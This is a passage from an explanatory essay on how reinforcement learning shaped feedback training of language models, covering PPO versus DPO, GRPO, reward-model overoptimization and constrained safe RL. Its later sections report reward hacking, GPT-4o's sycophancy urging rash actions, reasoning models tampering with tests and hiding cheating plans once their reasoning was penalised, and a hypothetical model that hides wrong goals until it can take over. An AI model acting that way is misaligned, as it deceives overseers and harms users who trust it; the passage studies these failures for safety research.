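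RAFT repeatedly trains the model to imitate the best answers, without a policy gradient, and it came within 2 points of RLOO on dialogue. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from generating several answers with the current model and using the reward model to compare them.

### Studies that favor PPO over DPO

Two other studies from 2024 put more work into PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) begins with a weakness in DPO's mathematics. Suppose there are three possible answers, the starting model gives A and B half the time each and never gives C, and the only data is one person's choice of A over B. DPO's loss depends only on how B's probability compares with A's, so a model that gives A 10 percent of the time, B never and C 90 percent of the time minimizes it, although nobody has judged C. RLHF's KL penalty would rule this out, because the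 starting model never produces C.

This is consistent with DPO's derivation, which shows that the best policy fits the comparisons but doesn't rule out worse policies that also fit them. The example is extreme, because real language models give every text at least a tiny probability. But in a toy experiment with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23 even though the data didn't cover it.

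The same weakness appeared with real data. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on comparisons about safety and helpfulness. When training started from a general imitation model, DPO produced safe answers 55.4 percent of the time and PPO 99.5 percent. DPO rose to 71.8 percent when the starting model first imitated safe answers from the same dataset. An iterated version of DPO, in which the model repeatedly wrote new answers and a reward model labeled them, reached 99.9 percent, but its answers were less helpful than PPO's. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred PPO to ordinary DPO by 42 percent to 30 and to iterated DPO by 36 to 28, with the rest ties.

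The gaps were widest in programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4 percent after PPO, 15.2 percent after imitation alone, 3.2 percent after iterated DPO and none after ordinary DPO. The ordinary DPO model had started writing meaningless code, so its score probably reflects a failed training run more than the quality of the method. The reward came from running each program on test cases, so these results don't show that PPO is better at learning from human judgments.

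Xu and colleagues write that PPO surpassed the other methods in all cases, but their tables contain exceptions. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO did slightly worse than plain imitation on one set of programming problems. In one of the safety tests, iterated DPO was safe 100 percent of the time, compared with 98.6 percent for PPO.

They also measured how much PPO depends on tuning, and found that tuning mattered much more for code than for dialogue. Their 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6 percent of the introductory problems in that other programming set before RL, and only 18.0 percent after basic PPO with small batches. Rescaling the advantages, using larger batches and letting the reference model for the KL penalty slowly follow the trained model raised this to 44.4 percent. On dialogue, the same changes raised the score on an independent reward model only from 0.706 to 0.718,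 while DPO scored 0.611.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran the most even-handed comparison. They started DPO and PPO from the same 13-billion-parameter model, trained both on the same five preference datasets and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. It was 2.9 points better at coding, 2.3 at safety and 1.3 at reasoning, but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. The safety advantage came almost entirely from one dataset, of votes by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website. On the other four, PPO was 0.2 points worse at safety on average.

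The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues trained DPO on 14 different datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Some human data made the model worse, and the best results came from AI-generated comparisons. This supports Schulman's remark on TalkRL that data quality often matters more than the algorithm.

The studies disagree about which method wins, partly because PPO's results depend on who tunes it. The evidence that sampling from the current model helps is more consistent. PPO, RLOO, RAFT and iterated DPO all sample this way, while ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set of answers. PPO's clipping and GAE are one way to learn from fresh answers, but they don't seem to be the best way for human feedback. However, these experiments used models of at most 34 billion parameters, and a large company with years of experience tuning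 PPO may get better results from it.

### Checkable rewards and the return of policy gradients

Karpathy wrote in August 2024 that nobody had convincingly done "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain at scale, because real rewards are hard to get there. They are easier to get in mathematics. If the right answer to a problem is known, a program can check the model's answer and award 1 point or none, without a reward model that predicts what people would like. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, made this kind of training famous.

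R1's algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO drops PPO's value network, which is typically as large as the language model itself. It has the model write a group of $G$ answers to each question and measures each answer's reward $r_i$ against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

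The rest of the objective is close to PPO. In the form given in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \Big(\min\left(q_i A_i,\ \bar q_i A_i\right) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho)\Big)\right]$$

where $q_i$ is the probability ratio between the new and old policies for answer $i$, and $\bar q_i$ is the same ratio after PPO's clipping. The KL penalty is now a separate term instead of part of the reward.

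If one of four answers is right, its advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58. RLOO's advantages, 1 and −1/3, are in the same proportion, so the two methods differ mainly in the division by the standard deviation and in the clipping. The division gives rare successes more weight. A right answer has an advantage of 3.9 if it is the only one among 16, but 1 if half the group is right. *Part I* (2025), a study of RL techniques for reasoning, explains that stressing the differences within a group keeps the training signal reliable even when rewards are sparse. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, there are no differences and the model learns nothing from that question.

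GRPO uses less memory than PPO, but its advantage estimates are noisier. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), the noise shrinks with the square root of the group size, so halving it takes four times as many answers. Even so, GRPO raised the score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter math model from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH, a harder set.

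GRPO keeps the clipped ratio from Schulman's 2017 PPO paper but drops GAE, which came from Berkeley, and the value network. The group's average reward serves as the baseline, the same role a baseline plays in the older REINFORCE algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites two 2025 successors to GRPO, DAPO and GSPO.

The use of policy gradients has since spread widely. The RLHF Book's *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling* describes "countless releases" that use this style of training. It adds that the training is brittle, prone to crashes, and seems to work only on strong models from about 2024 onwards. Many open-source tools for this training build on code that developers first optimized for RLHF.

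Researchers in 2026 treat RL as a standard ingredient. Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, told Patel that the transformer plus RL is "basically the current recipe". Schulman, now at Thinking Machines Lab, joined the same conversation, which included a segment titled "Why is RL working so well?" *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (May 2026) trained models to solve math problems with software tools, using a rule-based checker and no KL penalty. Omitting the penalty makes sense because a fixed rule, unlike a reward model, doesn't become unreliable on unfamiliar answers.

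The revival fits Karpathy's argument well, because RL became much more useful once developers had rewards they could trust. It is weaker evidence about alignment by feedback, because a program can check a sum, but Karpathy's other examples, summarizing an article and telling a joke, still depend on somebody's judgment. He has also since become more skeptical of RL. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning* reports that he sees the main challenge as building a large and varied set of environments where models can practice.

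### Could the program have begun without PPO?

Every experiment that replaced PPO built on earlier RLHF research. Rafailov's and Ahmadian's teams both used Anthropic's dialogue data and the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected for PPO training. DPO's derivation starts from the objective that Ziegler and colleagues had used. The experiments show that a developer with these resources can now align a chatbot without PPO, but they can't show what would have happened in 2017 if PPO and TRPO had not existed.

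The mathematics for alternatives to PPO already existed in 2019. The comparison model and REINFORCE were both decades old, and Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work for the formula for the best policy. Best-of-n needs only a reward model and time to generate extra samples. A team could have aligned GPT-2 that year with any of these methods.

The first study, which used robots and Atari games, is a harder case for simple methods. Its policies started out random and its episodes were long, so it had neither of the features that make these methods good enough for chatbots. Picking the best of 64 random attempts would not have taught a robot to do a backflip. The plain policy gradient would also have been a poor choice, given its results on robots in the large study at Google. Christiano's team used TRPO for the robots, although they thought other RL algorithms would work. Berkeley's tools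 were probably most useful at the beginning, when the researchers were trying to convince skeptics that training on human judgments was practical at all.

With language models, PPO's advantage may have been that it was already available. Ziegler's team could take the code from Baselines and ask questions of the colleagues who had written it. No one knows how much longer the work would have taken with another method.

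## Reward hacking in experiments and in deployed models

Most of the simpler methods that developers can use instead of PPO still describe the task as RL does, as scoring each output and making high-scoring outputs more likely. If RL influenced alignment by feedback mainly through this description, we would expect language models to share RL's best-known weakness, reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

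### The cleaning robot of 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues including Schulman and Christiano, used a fictional office-cleaning robot to describe accidents in AI. The group thought that talk of superintelligent machines had made the discussion of accidents too speculative, so they chose five problems for researchers to study in existing systems.

| Problem | Example with the robot | Counterpart in a chatbot |
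|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | It earns reward for seeing no mess, so it shuts off its vision | Answers that score well without being good |
| Scalable oversight | Nobody has time to inspect the office after every attempt | Raters can't check every claim in an answer |
| Distributional shift | Habits from the office are dangerous on a factory floor | The reward model has to score text unlike its training data |
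| Side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is faster | Few, until the model can use tools |
| Safe exploration | It pokes a wet mop into an electrical outlet | Few, until the model can use tools |

Reward hacking, scalable oversight and distributional shift carried over to language models almost unchanged. The GPT-2 model that copied whole sentences because its labelers liked them is an example of the first two. Side effects and safe exploration mattered less for early chatbots, because a bad answer during training reaches only a rater or a reward model. Amodei and colleagues had expected something like this, writing that systems that only give recommendations to people have relatively little potential to cause harm.

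The list was still in use eight years later, when *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discussed the same problems and the same robot. That paper also cites a survey, newer than the list, that adds monitoring and the wider effects of AI on society.

RL clearly influenced how "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) stated its problems. The paper gave the growing promise of RL as its first reason to expect more accidents, and said that some of the problems only make sense in RL. For scalable oversight, it proposed a kind of RL in which the agent sees its true reward in only a small share of episodes. One way to fill the gaps was to train a model to predict the reward. The paper presented this as feasible partly because policy-gradient methods with a good baseline already train a similar predictor. Christiano's team did something close to this with human comparisons a year later.

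This is the most direct written link between Schulman's specialty and the idea of a learned reward, but it doesn't show that Schulman supplied the idea. The proposal drew heavily on an informal essay by one of the authors, probably Christiano, who was already writing about training on human judgments.

Amodei and colleagues also foresaw two ways a learned reward could fail. They warned that an agent might exploit a reward function that gives absurdly high values somewhere in a large space of possibilities, as GPT-2 later did when it repeated the word "easily". They also noted that a reward function trained in advance and then frozen can't learn anything more, a problem that occurred on Pong in the 2017 study.

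The weakness is older than RL. Amodei and colleagues connected it to Goodhart's law from economics, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. In their example, a manager notices that a robot tends to use more bleach when it cleans well and starts rewarding it for using bleach, so the robot pours bleach down the drain.

### Measuring overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how far developers can optimize a language model against a reward model before its answers get worse. This would have taken a huge number of human judgments, so they instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they kept fixed. They treated its score as the truth and called it the "gold" reward model.

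The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which stood in for the imperfect reward model in ordinary RLHF. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the small model's score kept improving, an effect the researchers called overoptimization.

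They measured distance from the starting model by $d = \sqrt{D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho)}$, where $\pi$ is the optimized model and $\rho$ the starting model. Two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast the true score improves at first and $\beta$ how fast the reward model's errors eat into that gain. (This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty.)

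For best-of-n with the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the true score is 0.9 at $d = 1$, peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$, and returns to zero at $d = 10$, where the model is no better than before the optimization. Reaching $d = 5$ would mean picking the best of about 200 billion answers, whereas the researchers went up to 60,000. For RL with the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the true score peaks at about 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7 and returns to zero when $d$ is 7.4.

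The researchers found the formulas by trial and error, not from a theory, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The RL formula can't be right very close to the starting model, where it predicts an infinitely steep improvement.

Random error in the reward model can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose a reward model's score is the true score plus random noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point above average in true score. Optimization therefore raises the average true score half as much as the reward model's score, but never lowers it. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike the reward model's training data, where its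 scores no longer reflect quality.

Larger reward models and more data both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimization because it started out better, but it didn't exploit the reward model more than a smaller one did.

The KL penalty helped less than its role in RLHF would suggest. It made training stop closer to the starting model but did not improve the true score at any given distance, so ending the run early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that PPO's limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they did not know why. This is a small point in favor of the cautious updates Schulman had developed since TRPO.

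Fresh comparisons may help more. Schulman told Chauhan that the model has exploited flaws in the reward model after some RL, so developers collect new pairs of answers, retrain the reward model and run RL again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect of repeating this cycle. If $k$ rounds together cover a distance $d$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, the true score ends up $\beta d \log k$ higher than after a single run over the same distance. In the RL example, a single run to $d = 5$ gives a true score of 0.98, while two runs of 2.5 each would reach 2.71. The researchers did not test this prediction.

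Their setup also left out an important source of error. The gold model's labels were correct by definition, but real people sometimes choose an answer that only looks like what they want. The researchers expected their curves to stop holding if models became capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

### How much data a reward model needs

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of human feedback. In their simplified theory, the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of the answers suit any given prompt. If developers have $M$ comparisons and let the model move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point, the average gain $\Delta$ obeys

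$$\Delta \leq \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average, so extra comparisons bring quickly diminishing returns. If every answer suits every prompt, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only 38 percent. Once $K$ is larger than the data term, moving further from the starting model risks overoptimization without raising the ceiling.

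The assumption of independent rewards is unrealistic, because what a reward model learns about one answer also affects how it scores similar ones. Even so, the predicted dependence on data explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

### Long answers and flattery

A bias toward length is the most familiar flaw in reward models. If longer answers in the training data are usually better, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the language model then writes answers that are longer than they should be. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, where optimized models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

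Schulman told Chauhan that consistent biases among raters, who often prefer longer answers, worried him more than random disagreement. A large noisy dataset can be as good as a smaller clean one, but more data from the same people won't remove a bias they share. He thought developers could reduce the bias toward longer answers by telling raters to reward brevity.

Flattery caused a more serious failure in a product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behavior called sycophancy, noticeably more than before. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time,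 according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Willison (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered enough how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Goodhart's law would predict this problem, because training on today's reaction favors answers that please someone now, even though they may be bad for that person over a month.

It is harder to say how much of the failure came from RL. OpenAI's updates combine several kinds of training. In the company's description of the process, quoted by Willison (2025), the model is trained to imitate ideal responses after its initial training on text. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that models with no training on human feedback can also be sycophantic. They report that RLHF amplifies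 sycophancy in some cases, but that it is unclear how much it contributes.

OpenAI planned to change both its training methods and the standing instructions it gives the model. It no longer relied on the reward alone, but also instructed the model not to flatter.

### Reasoning models that cheat on tests

From 2025 on, OpenAI and Anthropic also reported reward hacking by reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train these models partly on checkable rewards, such as whether code passes tests. Some models learned to make the tests pass without solving the problem. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalized a model for revealing plans to cheat in its reasoning, it learned to hide the plans and often kept cheating. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also began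 to misbehave in unrelated situations.

These cases weaken the idea that checkable rewards solve the problem. Software tests cover only part of what a user wants, and a model with access to the files may be able to tamper with the tests. This cheating is closer than flattery is to the behavior of the cleaning robot that shuts off its vision. Human raters didn't cause it, since a program gave the reward.

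### Schulman's argument that approval is a safe goal

Schulman used RL reasoning to argue that chatbots were fairly safe. In 2023 he told Manke that people's misuse of models already concerned him. He saw a separate risk that an AI system with the wrong goals might behave well until it was powerful enough to take over, but he thought this quite unlikely. He reasoned that developers trained chatbots only to produce one message that a reader would approve of, so the models had no long-term goals and no reason to change anything in the outside world. He called arguments that such a system might be dangerous anyway "a little far-fetched".

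In May 2024 he told Patel that training models with RLHF "does feel very safe", for the same reason. His argument depends on the episodes being short. The reward comes as soon as the answer is finished, so training never strengthens a behavior because of its later effects on the world.

This is a reasonable argument about what training rewards, but it has two gaps. First, a model can do harm without a long-term goal. The sycophantic GPT-4o only had to produce messages that people liked, and some encouraged people to act rashly. The 2016 claim that systems can do little harm if they only make recommendations has the same gap when hundreds of millions of people follow those recommendations.

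Second, a trained model may not pursue what its training rewarded. Casper and colleagues stress that a model can learn the wrong goal even from a perfectly correct reward, if that goal happened to coincide with the intended one during training. They also argue that RLHF gives a question-answering model an incentive to steer people away from difficult topics. That incentive would arise only if training rewarded the model over several exchanges, so the objection is weaker against the single-message training that Schulman described.

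Right after calling RLHF safe, Schulman made an exception for models that had to carry out a long series of actions with tools. Such a model, he said, "might have some incentive to do a lot of wacky things" along the way. He still thought it would not necessarily care about anything except producing a good result, and he found it hard to imagine why it would need to take over the world to write an app. He worried more about open-ended assignments such as "make money".

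He expected the exception to become real before long. In the same interview he predicted that within a year or two models would carry out whole coding projects, partly because developers would train them on longer tasks. He did not find this frightening yet, because it was hard to get the models of the time to do anything coherent. Once they improved, he wanted developers to test them for misbehavior throughout training and monitor them after release.

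Coding agents now do the kind of work he was describing, so his 2023 argument no longer covers some of the most important systems. WebGPT already took many actions in each episode, but it could only search, read and quote web pages. An agent that can change files has far more ways to earn its reward, and if it tampers with its own tests, it is acting on something outside its answer. Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make overoptimization worse. They cite a 2026 theoretical model by Marklund and coauthors in which an agent choosing among a very large number of outcomes is likely to do catastrophically badly.

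Side effects and safe exploration also become relevant again when a model acts through tools. Of the problems Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, these two had seemed to matter least for chatbots. Their paper gave growing autonomy as one reason to expect more accidents.

### Does the fault lie with RL?

The survey by Casper and colleagues gives the broadest criticism of learned rewards. Four of its 32 authors are at UC Berkeley. The survey divides RLHF's problems into tractable ones, which better methods could solve, and fundamental ones, which developers can only avoid or offset with something other than RLHF. It classes reward hacking as fundamental.

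A reward model learns what people approve of, which may differ from what is good for them. One team trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by having people judge flat images of its attempts. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because viewers couldn't tell this from a real grasp. Raters also have trouble judging text. In a 2022 study, people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries still missed more than half of the critical errors.

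Casper and colleagues also cite mathematical work showing that unhackable rewards are very rare in complex settings, and experiments in which more capable agents hacked their rewards more often. These results suggest that the problem will not go away as models improve. They acknowledge, though, that RLHF can reduce reward hacking compared with hand-written rewards. That advantage was the original reason for learning rewards from people.

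The criticism is sound, but it would be wrong to blame policy gradients, because best-of-n sampling also overoptimizes and it doesn't change the language model. When Gao and colleagues compared RL with best-of-n at the same reward-model score, RL had the lower true score at first but then reached a higher peak.

DPO does no better, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. With all three methods, performance rose and then fell as models moved away from their starting point. With the weaker constraints, models performed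 best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse.

Two of the researchers, Rafailov and Finn, had helped invent DPO, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate its faults. Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted the researchers' results with half the error of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. Correcting for length did not solve the problem. With DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at predicting people's choices was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries, so a developer tracking that accuracy could easily miss the decline.

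Rafailov and colleagues attribute the failure to the small number of comparisons, which lets DPO favor answers that nobody has judged, as Xu and colleagues also found. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of widening it without limit, overoptimized less, and the largest IPO model hardly overoptimized at all.

The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived supports the same conclusion, because it applies however developers use the comparisons. Whether they train a reward model and run PPO or train the language model directly on the comparisons, the same data support only a limited gain.

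Replacing PPO therefore doesn't remove reward hacking. Best-of-n and DPO share RLHF's assumption that a hidden score explains people's choices and that a higher score is better, so their failures suggest that the fault lies in this assumption rather than in the RL algorithms. Training a model only to imitate good answers avoids optimizing a score, but people clearly preferred InstructGPT to the version trained that way.

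## Other safety programs from Berkeley, and feedback training at other labs

Abbeel co-wrote two well-known safety papers in 2016 and 2017, around the time OpenAI and DeepMind researchers were preparing their first study of human comparisons. In the 2016 paper, a robot works out what a person wants from what the person does. The 2017 paper limits what an agent may do while it learns. Neither used people's judgments of an AI system's behavior. If a background in deep RL at Berkeley led researchers to human feedback, Abbeel and others from his lab should have used it too when they turned to safety.

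### Constrained policy optimization

A designer who wants a robot to be both fast and careful can subtract a penalty from its reward for every accident, but has to guess how large the penalty should be. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route through a crowd, which earns 10 points and causes one collision, or a long empty route, which earns 6 points. The best policy always takes the short route if the penalty is below 4 points per collision, and always takes the long route if it is above 4. If the designer instead allows an average of one collision in ten trips, the best policy takes the short route a tenth of the time and earns 6.4 points on average.

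Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, built a limit of this kind into TRPO. All four authors were at Berkeley, and Abbeel also listed OpenAI as an affiliation. Their method, CPO, gives the agent a cost function alongside the reward and looks for the best policy whose expected total cost stays below a limit $d$. Each update solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \leq d, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \leq \delta$$

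Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $J_C(\pi_k)$ is its expected discounted cost. The cost advantage $A_C$ is how much more cost an action leads to than the policy's average action. The averages are over situations the current policy visits and actions the new policy would choose. Without the cost condition, this is essentially TRPO's update.

If the current policy's cost is 20, the limit is 25 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the new policy's cost advantage may average at most 0.05 per step, because the formula multiplies it by 100. But this is only an estimate, since the new policy will visit different situations. Achiam and colleagues proved that the true cost can exceed the limit by at most

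$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any one situation. With TRPO's settings, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this comes to 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. An $\epsilon_C$ of just 0.05 would permit a cost of 95 against a limit of 25, so the guarantee is very loose.

Achiam and colleagues also narrowed the gap between TRPO's theory and its practical version by finding a bound that uses the average KL divergence. The bound only limits how much worse an update can make the policy. They acknowledge that Peter Chen, another of Abbeel's students, had independently derived an equivalent bound.

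They tested CPO in rllab on two tasks. In one, a simulated robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay in a zone narrower than the circle. In the other, it collected green apples and had to avoid red bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit for a simple moving point, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, while plain TRPO exceeded it. A rival method, which adjusted the penalty during training, usually met the limit by the end but often exceeded it along the way. Fixed penalties were as sensitive to the chosen weight as in the delivery example. When the four-legged robot ran in a circle, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

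CPO limits only the average cost, so a delivery robot can stay within the limit even if it causes a collision on every tenth trip. Someone also has to write the cost function by hand, as with the reward for the robots that Schulman trained.

### Safety Gym

OpenAI released *Safety Gym* in November 2019, giving researchers a common set of simulated tasks for testing methods like CPO. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without entering hazardous areas, knocking into vases or touching moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes every episode, so the robot can't memorize a safe path. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested CPO and four other methods on the 18 tasks with safety requirements, allowing 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode.

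Two of the methods were Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. These subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward, raising $\lambda$ during training while the cost is over the limit and lowering it while the cost is under. The table gives each method's results relative to ordinary PPO, averaged over all 18 tasks.

| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
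| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

CPO earned more reward than the Lagrangian methods because it broke the limit on almost every task. Ray and colleagues write that this contradicts the 2017 result and suspect that approximation errors hurt CPO more on these harder tasks. Achiam was the first author of the 2017 paper and a joint first author of this one, so he had no reason to exaggerate his own algorithm's failure. The comparison was a little unfair to CPO because it left out the 2017 version's safety margin, which added the predicted risk of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost. The results also come from only three runs per task.

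The Lagrangian methods also had a problem. With the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian mostly kept to the cost limit but failed to do the task, earning essentially no reward.

In his Berkeley thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) treats Safety Gym as a turning point that revealed CPO's limits and led him to improve the Lagrangian approach instead. The weight $\lambda$ tends to overshoot because it keeps rising until the cost falls to the limit, which makes the cost and reward oscillate. Achiam and his collaborators addressed this with a PID controller, a tool from control engineering that also responds to the size of the current excess and how fast the cost is changing. This made training much more stable.

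Achiam worked at OpenAI alongside the people developing RLHF, and the Safety Gym paper partly explains why he pursued something else. In it, Ray and colleagues address the criticism that cost limits only move the alignment problem, because a designer can specify the cost as badly as the reward. They reply that the methods for learning a reward from people can also learn a cost. A learned rule against hitting people would apply whatever the robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another. They therefore see cost limits as an addition to human feedback. Amodei, the paper's third author, had co-written the first study of human comparisons.

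In the thesis, Achiam also criticized AI safety researchers for neglecting how nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers handle risk. Those engineers identify hazards, set explicit requirements and check that a system meets them throughout its life. He thought some researchers had gone too far in concluding that, because AI's behavior is hard to specify, old methods of specification wouldn't work for it. Christiano diagnosed the problem differently, although both men had Berkeley doctorates and worked at OpenAI.

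### Cost limits in language-model training

Cost limits returned in 2023, in work on language models at Peking University. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes training with two learned scores, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm. The reason for separating them is that a helpful answer can be harmful, as when someone asks how to make a weapon, and a single score has to trade one quality against the other. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the problem as

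$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[c(x,y)\right] \leq d$$

where $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ and $c$ is its cost. The algorithm maximizes $r - \lambda(c - d)$ and adjusts $\lambda$ as in Safety Gym. Suppose the limit is 0 and the model can give an answer with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, or a more cautious one with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The first scores $2 - \lambda$ and the second $1 + \lambda$, so the cautious answer wins once $\lambda$ passes 0.5.

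To train a cost model for this purpose, labelers mark each answer as safe or unsafe as well as comparing answers, because a comparison shows only which of two answers is more harmful, not whether either is over the limit. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the resulting loss, which pushes the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe answers below it.

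Berkeley's influence here is fairly direct, but it comes through the method that beat CPO. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset of human safety judgments, calls the algorithm PPO-Lagrangian, and *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) cites the Safety Gym paper for it. *Safe RLHF* also uses GAE to estimate the advantages for both scores. After training, Alpaca-7B, a small open model, gave answers with lower costs on prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. But *BeaverTails* measured this with a learned cost model, so some of the improvement may come from Alpaca-7B exploiting the cost model's mistakes.

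A limit on average cost is also a weak safeguard for a chatbot. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and a tenth, very harmful answer has a cost of 9, the average is 0, which meets a limit of 0. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), *Safe RLHF* gives no guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit. The 2025 paper's method aims to provide one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and makes the trade-off while the model writes its answer. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same idea to models that handle images, and robotics researchers continue to build on Safety Gym, as in the benchmark *GUARD* (2023).

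### From apprenticeship learning to a cooperative game

The other Berkeley program began with Abbeel's doctoral work. In apprenticeship learning, which he and Andrew Ng introduced in 2004, a machine watches an expert and assumes that the expert is maximizing an unknown reward. The reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. If $\phi$ lists the features and $w$ their weights, a policy's expected return is

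$$w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t \geq 0} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

So if the learner's discounted feature totals $\mu$ match the expert's, it earns the same return as the expert whatever the weights are, and it doesn't need to find out exactly what the expert values.

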